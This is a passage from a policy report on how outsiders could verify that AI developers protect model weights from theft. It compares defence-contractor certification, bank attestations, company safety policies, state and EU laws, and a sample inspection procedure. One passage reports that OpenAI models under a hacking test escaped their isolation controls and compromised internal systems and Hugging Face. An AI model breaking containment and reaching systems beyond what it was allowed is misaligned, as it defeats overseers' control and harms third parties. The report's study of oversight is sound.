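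Weighting the figure by traffic is also misleading for security. The 11 per cent of customers that missed the first deadline were more than a thousand institutions, but they sent less than 1 per cent of the messages. The number of badly guarded banks would matter more to a thief looking for a way in than how many messages they usually send. Bangladesh Bank was not a large user of the network, and the thieves needed only 35 messages.

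SWIFT's designers expected banks to read one another's attestations and act on them. A bank that saw a weak attestation could question the bank that filed it, hold that bank's unusual payments for review, set a limit or end the relationship. There is little public evidence of how often banks do any of this. Attestation rates do not measure it, because a bank can file an attestation that nobody asks to see.

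A receiving bank is likely to be cautious about dropping another bank as a customer. It earns fees from the business and may have hundreds of such customers to review. Dropping a bank in a poor country may cut off companies and families there that had no part in the problem. The receiving bank may also feel that it has done its duty by requesting the attestation and filing it. It is more likely to add checks on unusual payments, which cost less than dropping a customer and directly serve its own interests. Outsiders would see almost nothing of these checks.

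Like the Defense Department, SWIFT came to doubt its members' self-attestations, so it decided to require an independent assessment to support each one. It planned to start in 2020 but postponed this until 2021 because of the pandemic. The requirement is looser than CMMC's because a bank can use its own internal auditors or risk staff instead of an outside firm, provided they are independent of the people who run the controls. SWIFT can also order some customers to obtain an external assessment.

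Letting banks use internal auditors avoids much of the shortage of assessors that CMMC faces, since most large banks already employ internal auditors and supervisors already expect them to be independent. Internal auditors also know the bank's systems better than outside assessors would. But they share an employer with the people they assess, and a small bank may have only one or two. The three assessments at The Cyber AB suggest that outside assessors find things that staff have missed. They don't show how much of that benefit a separate department in the same organisation could provide.

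### Assessors who need their clients

Under CMMC, a contractor that needs a certificate picks an accredited firm from an online marketplace and pays it. The Cyber AB presents this as an advantage because it requires no government form or official's approval. But the assessor's income also depends on the companies it judges. A contractor that wants an easy assessment can ask others which firm is least demanding, and a strict firm may lose business without learning why.

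An outside assessor's conflict of interest differs from an employee's. An employee who finds a gap may fear embarrassment or a poor review, while an assessment firm may fear losing the client and others like it. The firm also has more experience and a reputation to protect, and its assessors can lose their credentials. An outside assessment is probably better than self-attestation, even when the client pays for it. But an honest client gains more than a dishonest one, because it chooses an assessor who will find its mistakes.

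CMMC has some protection against lenient assessors. An assessment firm must pass a government assessment of its own security, which is good evidence of its competence but weaker evidence of its independence. It must also follow a code of conduct, enforced by The Cyber AB, and upload its results to a government system, where officials could look for firms that pass nearly everyone. A contractor that disagrees with its assessor can appeal, and The Cyber AB makes the final decision if the two cannot settle the dispute. Appeals can correct harsh assessments but not lenient ones, because a contractor that has passed has no reason to appeal.

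The Cyber AB earns nothing from its contract with the department, so it presumably depends for income on the assessors, trainers and other businesses that it helps to regulate. In December 2025 it announced that ISACA, a professional association, would take over one of its roles, certifying individual assessors.

The best evidence on who should pay assessors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there, published in 2013. For one group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted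 less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether the source of the money mattered more than the repeated measurements. A chimney is also easier to measure twice than a company's security. Still, CMMC could copy most of the design. Contractors could pay a standard fee into a fund, which would assign an accredited firm from the marketplace, and the government's assessors could repeat a small sample of assessments without telling the firms in advance which ones. Contractors would lose their choice of assessor and perhaps some of the price competition. The change would also matter beyond defence, because two of the three compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI developers would use a third-party assessor.

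The Cyber AB thinks the department can choose only between self-assessment, government inspection and certification by outside firms. It considers government inspection impossible on the necessary scale, and it is probably right, since there are tens of thousands of companies to visit. But the Gujarat auditors show that there are options in between. They were private firms, but the factories neither chose them nor paid them directly.

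### Whether assessed companies lose less

The evidence that self-reports overstate compliance is fairly strong but uneven. Auditors found missing controls at contractors in 2019, MORSECORP overstated its score by 246 points, and The Cyber AB overrated itself with no apparent intent to deceive. The size of the typical error is unknown because auditors and prosecutors did not examine a representative sample of companies.

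The evidence that outside assessment prevents thefts is much weaker. A certificate means that an assessor found the required controls in place, and there are good reasons to think those controls stop many attacks. But nobody has shown publicly that the 2,000 certified contractors lose less information than similar contractors that assess themselves. SWIFT's attestation rates also don't show whether banks with better attestations suffer fewer thefts. Thefts continued after the first attestation deadline (Banco de Chile lost about $10 million in May 2018), but a few cases cannot show whether there would have been more thefts without the programme.

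Contractors already have to file incident reports, so the Defense Department could compare the number from certified companies with the number from companies that only assessed themselves. It would have to interpret the result carefully. Companies that volunteer for certification early may have been more secure to begin with, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Certified companies may also be better at noticing intruders, which would lead them to report more incidents and make certification look less effective.

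A gradual rollout would have reduced the first problem. Under Phase 2, some companies would have needed a certificate early because their contracts happened to come up for award, while similar companies waited a year or two. The department could have compared the two groups before everyone was certified. The suspension makes that comparison much harder, since nearly all companies that now seek a certificate do so by choice or because a customer insists.

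Testers could also provide evidence by attacking both self-assessed and certified companies. The Cyber AB has proposed adding such tests to CMMC because they show whether controls hold up against a real adversary. It warns that contractors often skip them because of the price, and it wants the government to subsidise testers on an approved list. If the testers broke into self-assessed companies much more often than certified ones of the same size, the case for paying outside assessors would be a good deal stronger.

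## Who checks AI developers' security now

Like American defence contractors, the companies that train the most advanced AI models describe how they protect their secrets, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. But contractors share a list of 110 requirements, while each AI developer writes its own. Brundage et al. (2026) wrote that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether the companies were keeping even their own security commitments.

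By December 2026, several American states had passed laws on advanced AI, the European Union had begun to enforce one, and many competing bills were pending in Congress. Most of these measures address what a model might do when someone uses it, and few provide for inspections to check whether it could be stolen.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made one of the more specific public claims about security. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stronger protection as models became more dangerous. ASL-3 covered both users who might ask a model for help with weapons and thieves who might steal its weights.

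In the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. The policy's list left out states that target Anthropic in particular. That put ASL-3 close to RAND's SL3, the level for organised crime and insiders.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list in a new version of the policy, excluding "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard, though it had not concluded that it was.

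Anthropic presented the change of scope as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before saying it had met it. The new wording is defensible because it is very hard to stop an engineer who runs the systems from copying what is on them, and most employees stayed within the standard's scope. But the excluded employees are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit. Herman Simm was in that position in Estonia. A standard can honestly leave such people out if readers know it has done so, but anyone who remembered only the name "ASL-3" would have missed the change.

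Anthropic also published a report on the measures. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a list of the only programs staff computers may run. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. The report was the company's own account. It was useful for learning what kinds of control Anthropic had, but readers could not tell from it how well the controls worked.

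Under its policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to review its analysis of threats, auditors to test a sample of controls, and skilled outside hackers to attack its systems. The findings were to go to Anthropic's management. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, would check whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether anyone could steal the weights. The British and American governments' AI institutes tested the other half of ASL-3 by looking for ways past the filters that stop Claude from giving dangerous answers. Those tests provide little evidence about who could copy the model.

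Like OpenAI and Google, Anthropic also holds ordinary commercial security certificates, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which companies buy to reassure business customers. An outside auditor issues them after examining how the company manages information security, within a scope the company proposes. They are some evidence of good security, because a firm that can't keep track of staff passwords is unlikely to guard model weights well. But an auditor can issue one without asking whether ten professional criminals could steal the weights within a few months.

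### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing organisation METR, compares the policies of 12 companies. Their common components include model weight security and capability thresholds, which are the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new protection. The three leading developers connect the two in different ways. The table describes the 2025 versions of their policies, which all three can rewrite at will.

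| Developer | What its security should stop | Who inside the company judges | What the policy says about outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organised crime, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Independent security tests for management, and a yearly review of procedure |
| OpenAI | Threats that its own analysis identifies | A Safety Advisory Group | Suggests regular audits by outside firms |
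| Google DeepMind | The attackers in RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Internal safety councils | Aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not dealt with |

Google DeepMind's security recommendations are the easiest for an outsider to understand because they use RAND's scale. It recommended that the whole industry adopt SL2 for models that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But it openly warned that its own adoption might depend on what other companies did, which is the competitive problem that a shared standard is supposed to solve.

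OpenAI's policy requires stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability in a field such as biology or hacking. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, and although a board committee can be independent of the managers it questions, it normally learns about the company's defences from the people who built them.

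The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a limited outside view of developers' security. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI ranked first in the sixth, risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of external testers. Companies score higher for publishing their policies and letting outsiders test their models, so the grades don't show that Anthropic's weights are harder to steal than OpenAI's.

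An accident in July 2026 provided better evidence about security than any of these documents. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the outside world. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they compromised parts of the company's internal research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

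This shows that OpenAI was wrong about one set of barriers. It doesn't show how well the company keeps intruders out, because the models had reduced safeguards for the test and were already inside its systems. OpenAI says it has since restructured its research systems, cut its training clusters off from the internet, and set its strongest models to look for ways out. It built these measures to keep models in, but a thief trying to send a very large file out of the same cluster would also have to get past them.

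### What the state laws check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how their cybersecurity practices protect unreleased model weights from theft or alteration. Developers may redact details that would help an attacker. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that makes a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework.

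SB 53 therefore turns a voluntary statement into one with legal consequences, much as the False Claims Act does for contractors. It doesn't set a minimum level of security or provide for inspections. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer has to report unauthorised access to the weights if it leads to death or injury, so a theft may not count until someone has used the weights to hurt people, and by then the state could do little about it.

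A framework is also easy to write. METR (2025) has released a public-domain sample, based on California's law and the European code, with blanks for a company to fill in. METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could fill it in carefully, comply with much of the paperwork and still be easy to steal from. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already did became law. That helps explain why these laws rely so heavily on documents.

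In September 2026 California added two laws on independent auditing of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These laws help developers and regulators find a reputable auditor. But both describe the auditor's subject as AI systems and models, and someone good at testing a chatbot's answers may know little about locks, passwords and insider threats.

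Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires safeguards for model weights. Tam reports in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, that annual independent compliance audits begin there in 2028. If the audits cover the weights, this would be the first American state law to have outsiders check a developer's security every year. In a "compliance" audit, the auditors could test the safeguards by trying to copy the weights with only one approval, or they could just confirm that the company has a policy requiring two. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, before the Illinois audits start.

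California may catch up if it adopts the recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November from four experts he had asked to review the state's laws. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent verification while companies train, develop and release their models. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) says their 85-page report is also meant to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and don't just perform "regulatory theater". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and legally protecting contractors and former employees who speak out.

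The last of these could matter a lot for security. The people who knew about Guy Burgess's behaviour, or about the broken camera at Y-12, were insiders. A contractor who maintains a developer's servers may know that the second approver signs everything, but currently has less protection than an employee for reporting this to the state.

That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the claim. Such a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that published frameworks leave out, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

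### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act addresses security more directly, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Each signatory still sets its own security goal, but it must tell a regulator which attackers it aims to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and adopt measures that achieve this.

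The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer. The Commission sent requests about security practices in August 2026.

If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. This is a strong power for finding out what a model can do but a weaker one for checking security, because querying a model over the internet reveals almost nothing about who could steal it. The provisions on evaluation don't describe visiting the data centre or interviewing the staff who work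 there.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Do outsiders test security itself? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No; they read what the company publishes and reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; the state is speeding up their introduction | Not necessarily; they concern auditors of AI systems and models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Possibly, depending on how auditors read their task |
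| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with powers to fine | Mostly on paper; the Commission can also evaluate models |
| White House model reviews | Voluntary | No public sign of it; they examine what models can do |

### Voluntary reviews and a White House accord

The last row of the table refers to an order President Trump signed in June 2026, under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before wider release. A group led by the National Security Agency designed the reviews. The White House has kept the framework confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

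The reviews are less voluntary than they sound. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an export control order shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days while officials were drawing up the framework. After that, a company may find it hard to refuse a request. The government evidently has plenty of leverage over developers and could use some of it to ask whether model weights are secure, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

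Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of the secrecy, arguing that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new AI capabilities, including offensive hacking skills that it would want to keep to itself. De Mooy thinks the government could keep its tests secret and still publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware have worked that way for decades, letting companies look up whether the rules cover their products without learning how the government would test them. The same division would suit weight security, where a government could announce that it checks every developer above a certain size against SL3, and say how many passed, without publishing a list of weak points.

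On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor of "internal controls" might examine how a company protects its model weights, or might only check that the required committees meet. The companies would presumably choose and pay the auditor, which would create the same conflict of interest that defence contractors' assessors have.

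Anthropic had promised more than this two weeks earlier, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting outside evaluators who would work there continuously. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. On 30 November Amodei proposed that the law require such evaluators and give them "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

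Employee-like access would suit a security assessor very well, partly because it would allow unplanned conversations, which the delegates of 1952 never had. But an evaluator with lasting access to the systems that process the weights would also be the kind of insider that Anthropic excluded in 2025 from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The companies can largely avoid this risk, because someone who checks security needs to see logs, settings and access lists but rarely needs access to the weights. It is unclear from the pledges whether the evaluators will look at security at all, since the pledges' proponents talk mostly about dangerous behaviour by the models.

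### Examiners who stay

One proposal does give outsiders the task of checking protection against theft. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy paper from November, would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and models, and would test whether its safeguards match each model's risk and "protect it from theft and misuse". They would stay out of business decisions and content moderation.

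The paper borrows this idea from banking and nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the largest sites year-round. It also mentions the Defense Department, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. The examiners would need a standard to judge against. The paper recommends that the government's standards institute, the Energy Department's national laboratories and other agencies write a hazard scale within six months, with safeguards for each level. RAND's levels would give them a starting point for the part about theft, but RAND has written detailed controls only for SL3, and the examiners would be working at companies that a foreign state has strong reason to target.

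Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines such a system at an invented company, Unicorn AI, where ten to 12 examiners are stationed. They read internal test results and the records of who raised a concern with whom, but they don't run the company or approve its research. Over time they learn which tests are rigorous and which are for show. When a test that used to take six weeks takes two, the lead examiner asks why. Every quarter the company reports how much of its research it has automated, and the examiners separately file their own estimate. The regulator treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign that something is wrong.

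That last method would also work for security. A company could report how many people have access to the weights, and the examiners could check the figure with their own count. But Unicorn's plan covers five dangers, from biological weapons to manipulation, and theft of the weights isn't one of them. The examiners in the story never check the company's physical security either. People who write about AI oversight tend to focus on the danger from the model and assume that the company's offices are a safe place to study it.

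The small number of AI companies makes this approach more practical. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the imaginary scheme, so teams at all 12 would need between 120 and 144 examiners. By comparison, the Defense Department's contractors would have needed about 25,500 outside assessments a year. The government could never visit every machine shop in its supply chain, but it can visit a dozen AI companies if it can hire people with the right skills and clearances, whom the companies would also like to employ.

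Officials stationed permanently at a site can stop noticing faults they see every day, a drawback that neither proposal covers in much detail. The Energy Department's local office at Y-12, for example, tolerated a growing list of broken equipment. Visiting inspectors know less about a site but can still notice problems that resident officials have grown used to. Regular outside visits would help keep a resident team alert, and rotating its members would make it harder for them to become too friendly with the people they oversee.

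Examiners also add to the number of people a spy could recruit. If 24 people at a company can access the weights and the company gives 12 examiners the same access, the total grows by half. As with the embedded evaluators, it is sensible to let examiners inspect the security controls without giving them access to the weights.

### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues at RAND offer the most systematic comparison of ways to govern developers' security. From seven case studies and interviews with people in government, AI companies and cybersecurity, they concluded that a successful regime needs clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, a way to enforce it, and an institution with enough authority and expertise. When one of these is weak, more companies leave gaps in their security. California's SB 53 has some enforcement but hardly any verification, and its security requirements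 amount to having companies describe what they do.

The RAND team then rated four approaches the United States could take. Three are compliance regimes, and the fourth is self-regulation with some government help.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
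| Voluntary certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first approach, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers in person, receive quarterly reports on risk, and have its own testers try to break into their systems. RAND thinks this approach has the greatest potential to set and enforce measures that could stop attacks by states. The second would extend FedRAMP, the government's programme for cloud services, and the third would rely on an industry body whose members agree to follow its decisions. Both of these approaches would use outside auditors and regular scans for known weaknesses, but not government break-in tests.

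These ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how many thefts each approach would prevent. They also apply only if a regime keeps going once it has started. The second approach resembles the Defense Department's suspended certification scheme, since both make security a condition of selling to the government. AI developers are far richer than the small suppliers who objected to that scheme, so they would have a weaker argument about cost, but they are also better at lobbying.

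RAND sees merit in the lighter options. Companies that help to write a standard may feel that it is theirs and follow it more sincerely, and they know which requirements would stop their researchers from working. Self-regulation can also include help that only a government can give. Officials could share intelligence about foreign hackers, vet developers' staff, and test developers' defences at their request. Vetting would fill a gap, because a company has no lawful way to find out what an intelligence agency knows about a job applicant.

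RAND advises choosing remedies according to how severe the danger is. Strict government standards may be worth their cost if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but more ordinary risks call for more ordinary remedies. This advice is sensible, but the companies, the White House and the governor of California disagree about how severe the danger is.

### Arguments for and against letting outsiders in

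Speed and expertise are strong arguments for self-regulation. OpenAI says it has significantly restructured its internal research systems since July. A regulator would have needed longer than that to define the problem, and the Defense Department still assesses contractors against a version of its standard that the standards institute replaced in 2024. The Semafor column notes that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, and the engineers who built a training cluster are likely to know its weak points better than any outside inspector.

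Outside checkers are also a security risk, because anyone who studies a company's defences could be bribed, hacked or careless. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would make the National Security Agency's reviews compulsory. As described, those reviews would test a model for dangerous capabilities, so they would not establish whether its developer can keep the model secure.

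The first two arguments are better reasons for letting companies fix their security than for letting them grade it. A developer can rebuild its network in a month and show an examiner the result afterwards. The engineers who know the weak points also have to report them to their managers, and people in that position at Y-12 and The Cyber AB overrated their own work with no obvious plan to deceive. The danger from outsiders is more serious. It justifies using a small number of vetted checkers who see only what they need, rather than having every state, customer and insurer send its own team.

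Some of the companies now support a degree of outside review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal law, under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers as well as their models. The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could displace Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. Whether that improved or weakened security would depend on what the federal evaluators had to examine.

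The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would make very large developers retain a federally licensed verification organisation. The organisation would assess them continuously and see material left out of the public versions of their documents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry body modelled on FINRA, which writes rules for American stockbrokers and examines them with its own staff, overseen by a federal regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body would be a shared agency, and its value would depend on who appointed its leaders and whether it could punish its largest members.

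None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is still unclear what Congress will do, and that states may move faster.

Few organisations can do this work, whichever approach is adopted. Irregular, a security firm, has tested models' hacking skills for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR also works with several developers. A shared tester learns from each client, and its results are easier to compare. But if it sets up a test badly, it may repeat the mistake at the next company, and anyone who broke into its records could learn about several developers at once. It also has so few possible clients that it can't easily afford to lose one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California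 Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be asked back, CalMatters reports.

California's experts suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider choosing which auditor each company gets. Random assignment helped in Gujarat, where there were many auditors to choose from. With only two or three capable firms and a handful of developers, everyone would expect each firm to audit the same company again soon.

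## How joint inspection of model-weight security could work

There seems to be no published, detailed plan for governments or AI developers to inspect one another's protection of model weights. The closest is the government inspection regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch for American companies, but it gives no role to competitors or foreign governments. Researchers have studied at length how states could check each other's AI projects, mostly to detect whether a state has trained a model it promised not to train. Some of their methods would also help an inspector assess whether a thief could steal a model's weights.

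### What researchers on AI verification have studied

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. Five, such as satellite images and customs records, need no permission from the suspected country. Three require it to admit inspectors, and two depend on specially designed chips. Of the ten, inspections of AI developers, which combine interviews with reviews of documents and possibly code, come closest to a security inspection.

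Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one government could locate another's AI chips, rule out a large training run on them and confirm that a model under test is the real one. They think many of the best technical methods need years of development, but that physical access can often replace them, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. Weight security matters because a government that wants to monitor every running copy of a model has to know where the copies are. One approach is to keep the weights inside a single data centre and watch it closely, which works only if the monitoring government can verify that the weights can't get out.

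The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who interviewed 18 experts. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence about what thousands of chips have been doing:

1. Security features built into the chips.
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure such things as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
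5. Interviews with staff.
6. Each country's own intelligence work.

Their plan largely leaves out companies' general cybersecurity. It covers theft mainly as a risk of verification, because a careless check could expose the models, data and code it examines. The last three layers would also work for a security inspection, since an employee can report a broken lock as easily as a secret training run. The sensors would contribute much less, because a power meter can help show that a data centre is training a model but can't show who has a key to the server room.

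The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for the spread of weapons, American and Russian arsenals, or nuclear tests. Governments also overcame serious worries about secrecy, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting AI verification with a limited scheme that governments can expand. But he was writing about chips, which come from a few factories and stay where they are installed, whereas anyone with access to a weights file can copy it in minutes or hours.

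Inspectors would also need a standard that covers weights explicitly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not define model weights as critical data or provide common terms for events such as their theft. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 fill part of that gap. NIST, the American standards institute, published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026 and is adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI systems, including their weights.

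### Certifying countries, and hosting weights abroad

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether each government had adequate rules for AI and enforced them, and each government would inspect its own developers. Similarly, in civil aviation, a United Nations agency audits each country's aviation authority, which supervises the airlines. Under the proposal, certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips.

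The proposal concerns AI safety in general, but governments could apply it to weight security. International auditors would study a country's laws, its inspectors' reports and the penalties it had imposed, without entering a developer's server room. This would need few auditors and reveal few secrets. It would also share the weakness of NATO's system, where visitors get much of their information from the national authority. An international body could reduce this dependence by watching national inspectors do part of their job, as the American government does with the firms that assess defence contractors. It would still struggle to withdraw a certificate from the United States, home to several of the leading developers, because the other members would be very unlikely to boycott American AI over a poor audit.

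The United States has tried a more direct method, setting security conditions for foreign data centres to receive American chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a programme that let approved data centres import advanced chips without a licence for every shipment, provided they accepted visits from American officials. A January 2025 rule went further, requiring licences for sending the weights of the most capable unpublished models to most countries. It also set physical, cyber and personnel security requirements for operators that wanted to build large data centres abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

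The department then attached security and reporting conditions to individual approvals, including those of November 2025 for the companies G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. In July 2026 *Verifying The Stack*, a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, still described this as a regulatory interregnum and discussed what a successor should contain. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy institute IAPS, suggests a security standard that starts with current best practice and gradually rises until it can stop state attackers. Governments could write the standard into export conditions, and companies could use it to reassure insurers and customers.

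Export conditions have an advantage over most of the earlier cases, because the inspecting government controls something the host wants to keep buying. But they only work in one direction, so the United Arab Emirates gets no right to ask how well an American company guards its weights in Texas. The chips also stay in the host country if it later falls out with the United States, although American companies could stop sending new ones.

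NIST's draft treats security in a rented data centre as the shared responsibility of the operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The operator may control the doors, a cloud company the network and the developer the passwords, so an inspector with permission from only one of them can't check the whole route to the weights.

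### One inspection, from declaration to repair

Outsiders disagree about whether leading developers meet even SL3. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that none did, while *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The hypothetical inspection below, of a developer with three sites, shows how a team could check. It follows New START's order of events and uses RAND's controls.

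1. The developer declares every site that holds the weights and every copy at each site. Backups count, and so do checkpoints, the versions saved during training. The developer also lists every connection out of the server rooms and says how many people can reach the weights.
2. A senior executive signs a statement that gives the status of each of the 262 controls. A fault that the developer declares now, with a plan to repair it, does not count as a false statement later.
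3. The team arrives at short notice and names one of the three sites. From then on, staff may change security settings only in an emergency, and they log every change.
4. The two sides draw 30 controls at random.
5. The inspectors test the 30 controls and write down the result of each test before they discuss it with the host.
6. The host receives the full report. The other parties receive a short one.
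7. The host repairs each fault by a deadline, and inspectors return to test the repair.

Neither side should be able to influence the draw. Each could seal a number in an envelope. They would then open both envelopes, add the numbers and feed the total into a published program that picks 30 controls. If either side chose its number at random and kept it secret, the other could not steer the result.

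Each test should show whether the control works in practice. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a shorter list for AI systems in general, includes several controls for stored weights that inspectors could test this way.

| Control | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Store weights on secure servers, not local devices | Pick ten researchers' laptops and search them for weight files |
| Keep camera footage and entry logs for 90 days | Name a door and an hour 11 weeks ago, ask for both records and compare them |
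| Track and destroy discarded hardware | Take five disks from old purchase records and ask to see each disk or the proof of its destruction |
| Let only authorised people start or change a training run | Ask an employee without that permission to try, using a harmless test job |

The inspectors could test two-person approval on a dummy file, so they would not need access to the real weights. They could also pick 20 past requests to copy the weights and ask the second approver, alone, why each copy was necessary. A team of six working for five days could spend an average of one person-day on each of the 30 controls, though some tests would take an hour and others most of a week.

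The short report might say that 27 controls passed, that one of the three failures was serious, and when the repairs were due. It would not say which controls had failed. The host could answer each criticism in writing, as the American, British and French governments were supposed to do after 1952, but with a deadline for the repair. A fault that leaves the weights open to theft might need a temporary fix within 24 hours and a permanent one within 30 days. If the host missed a deadline, the other parties would be told and the penalties could increase. Mitch and colleagues suggest escalating penalties, from a corrective plan to an order to suspend operations.

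### The arithmetic of 30 controls

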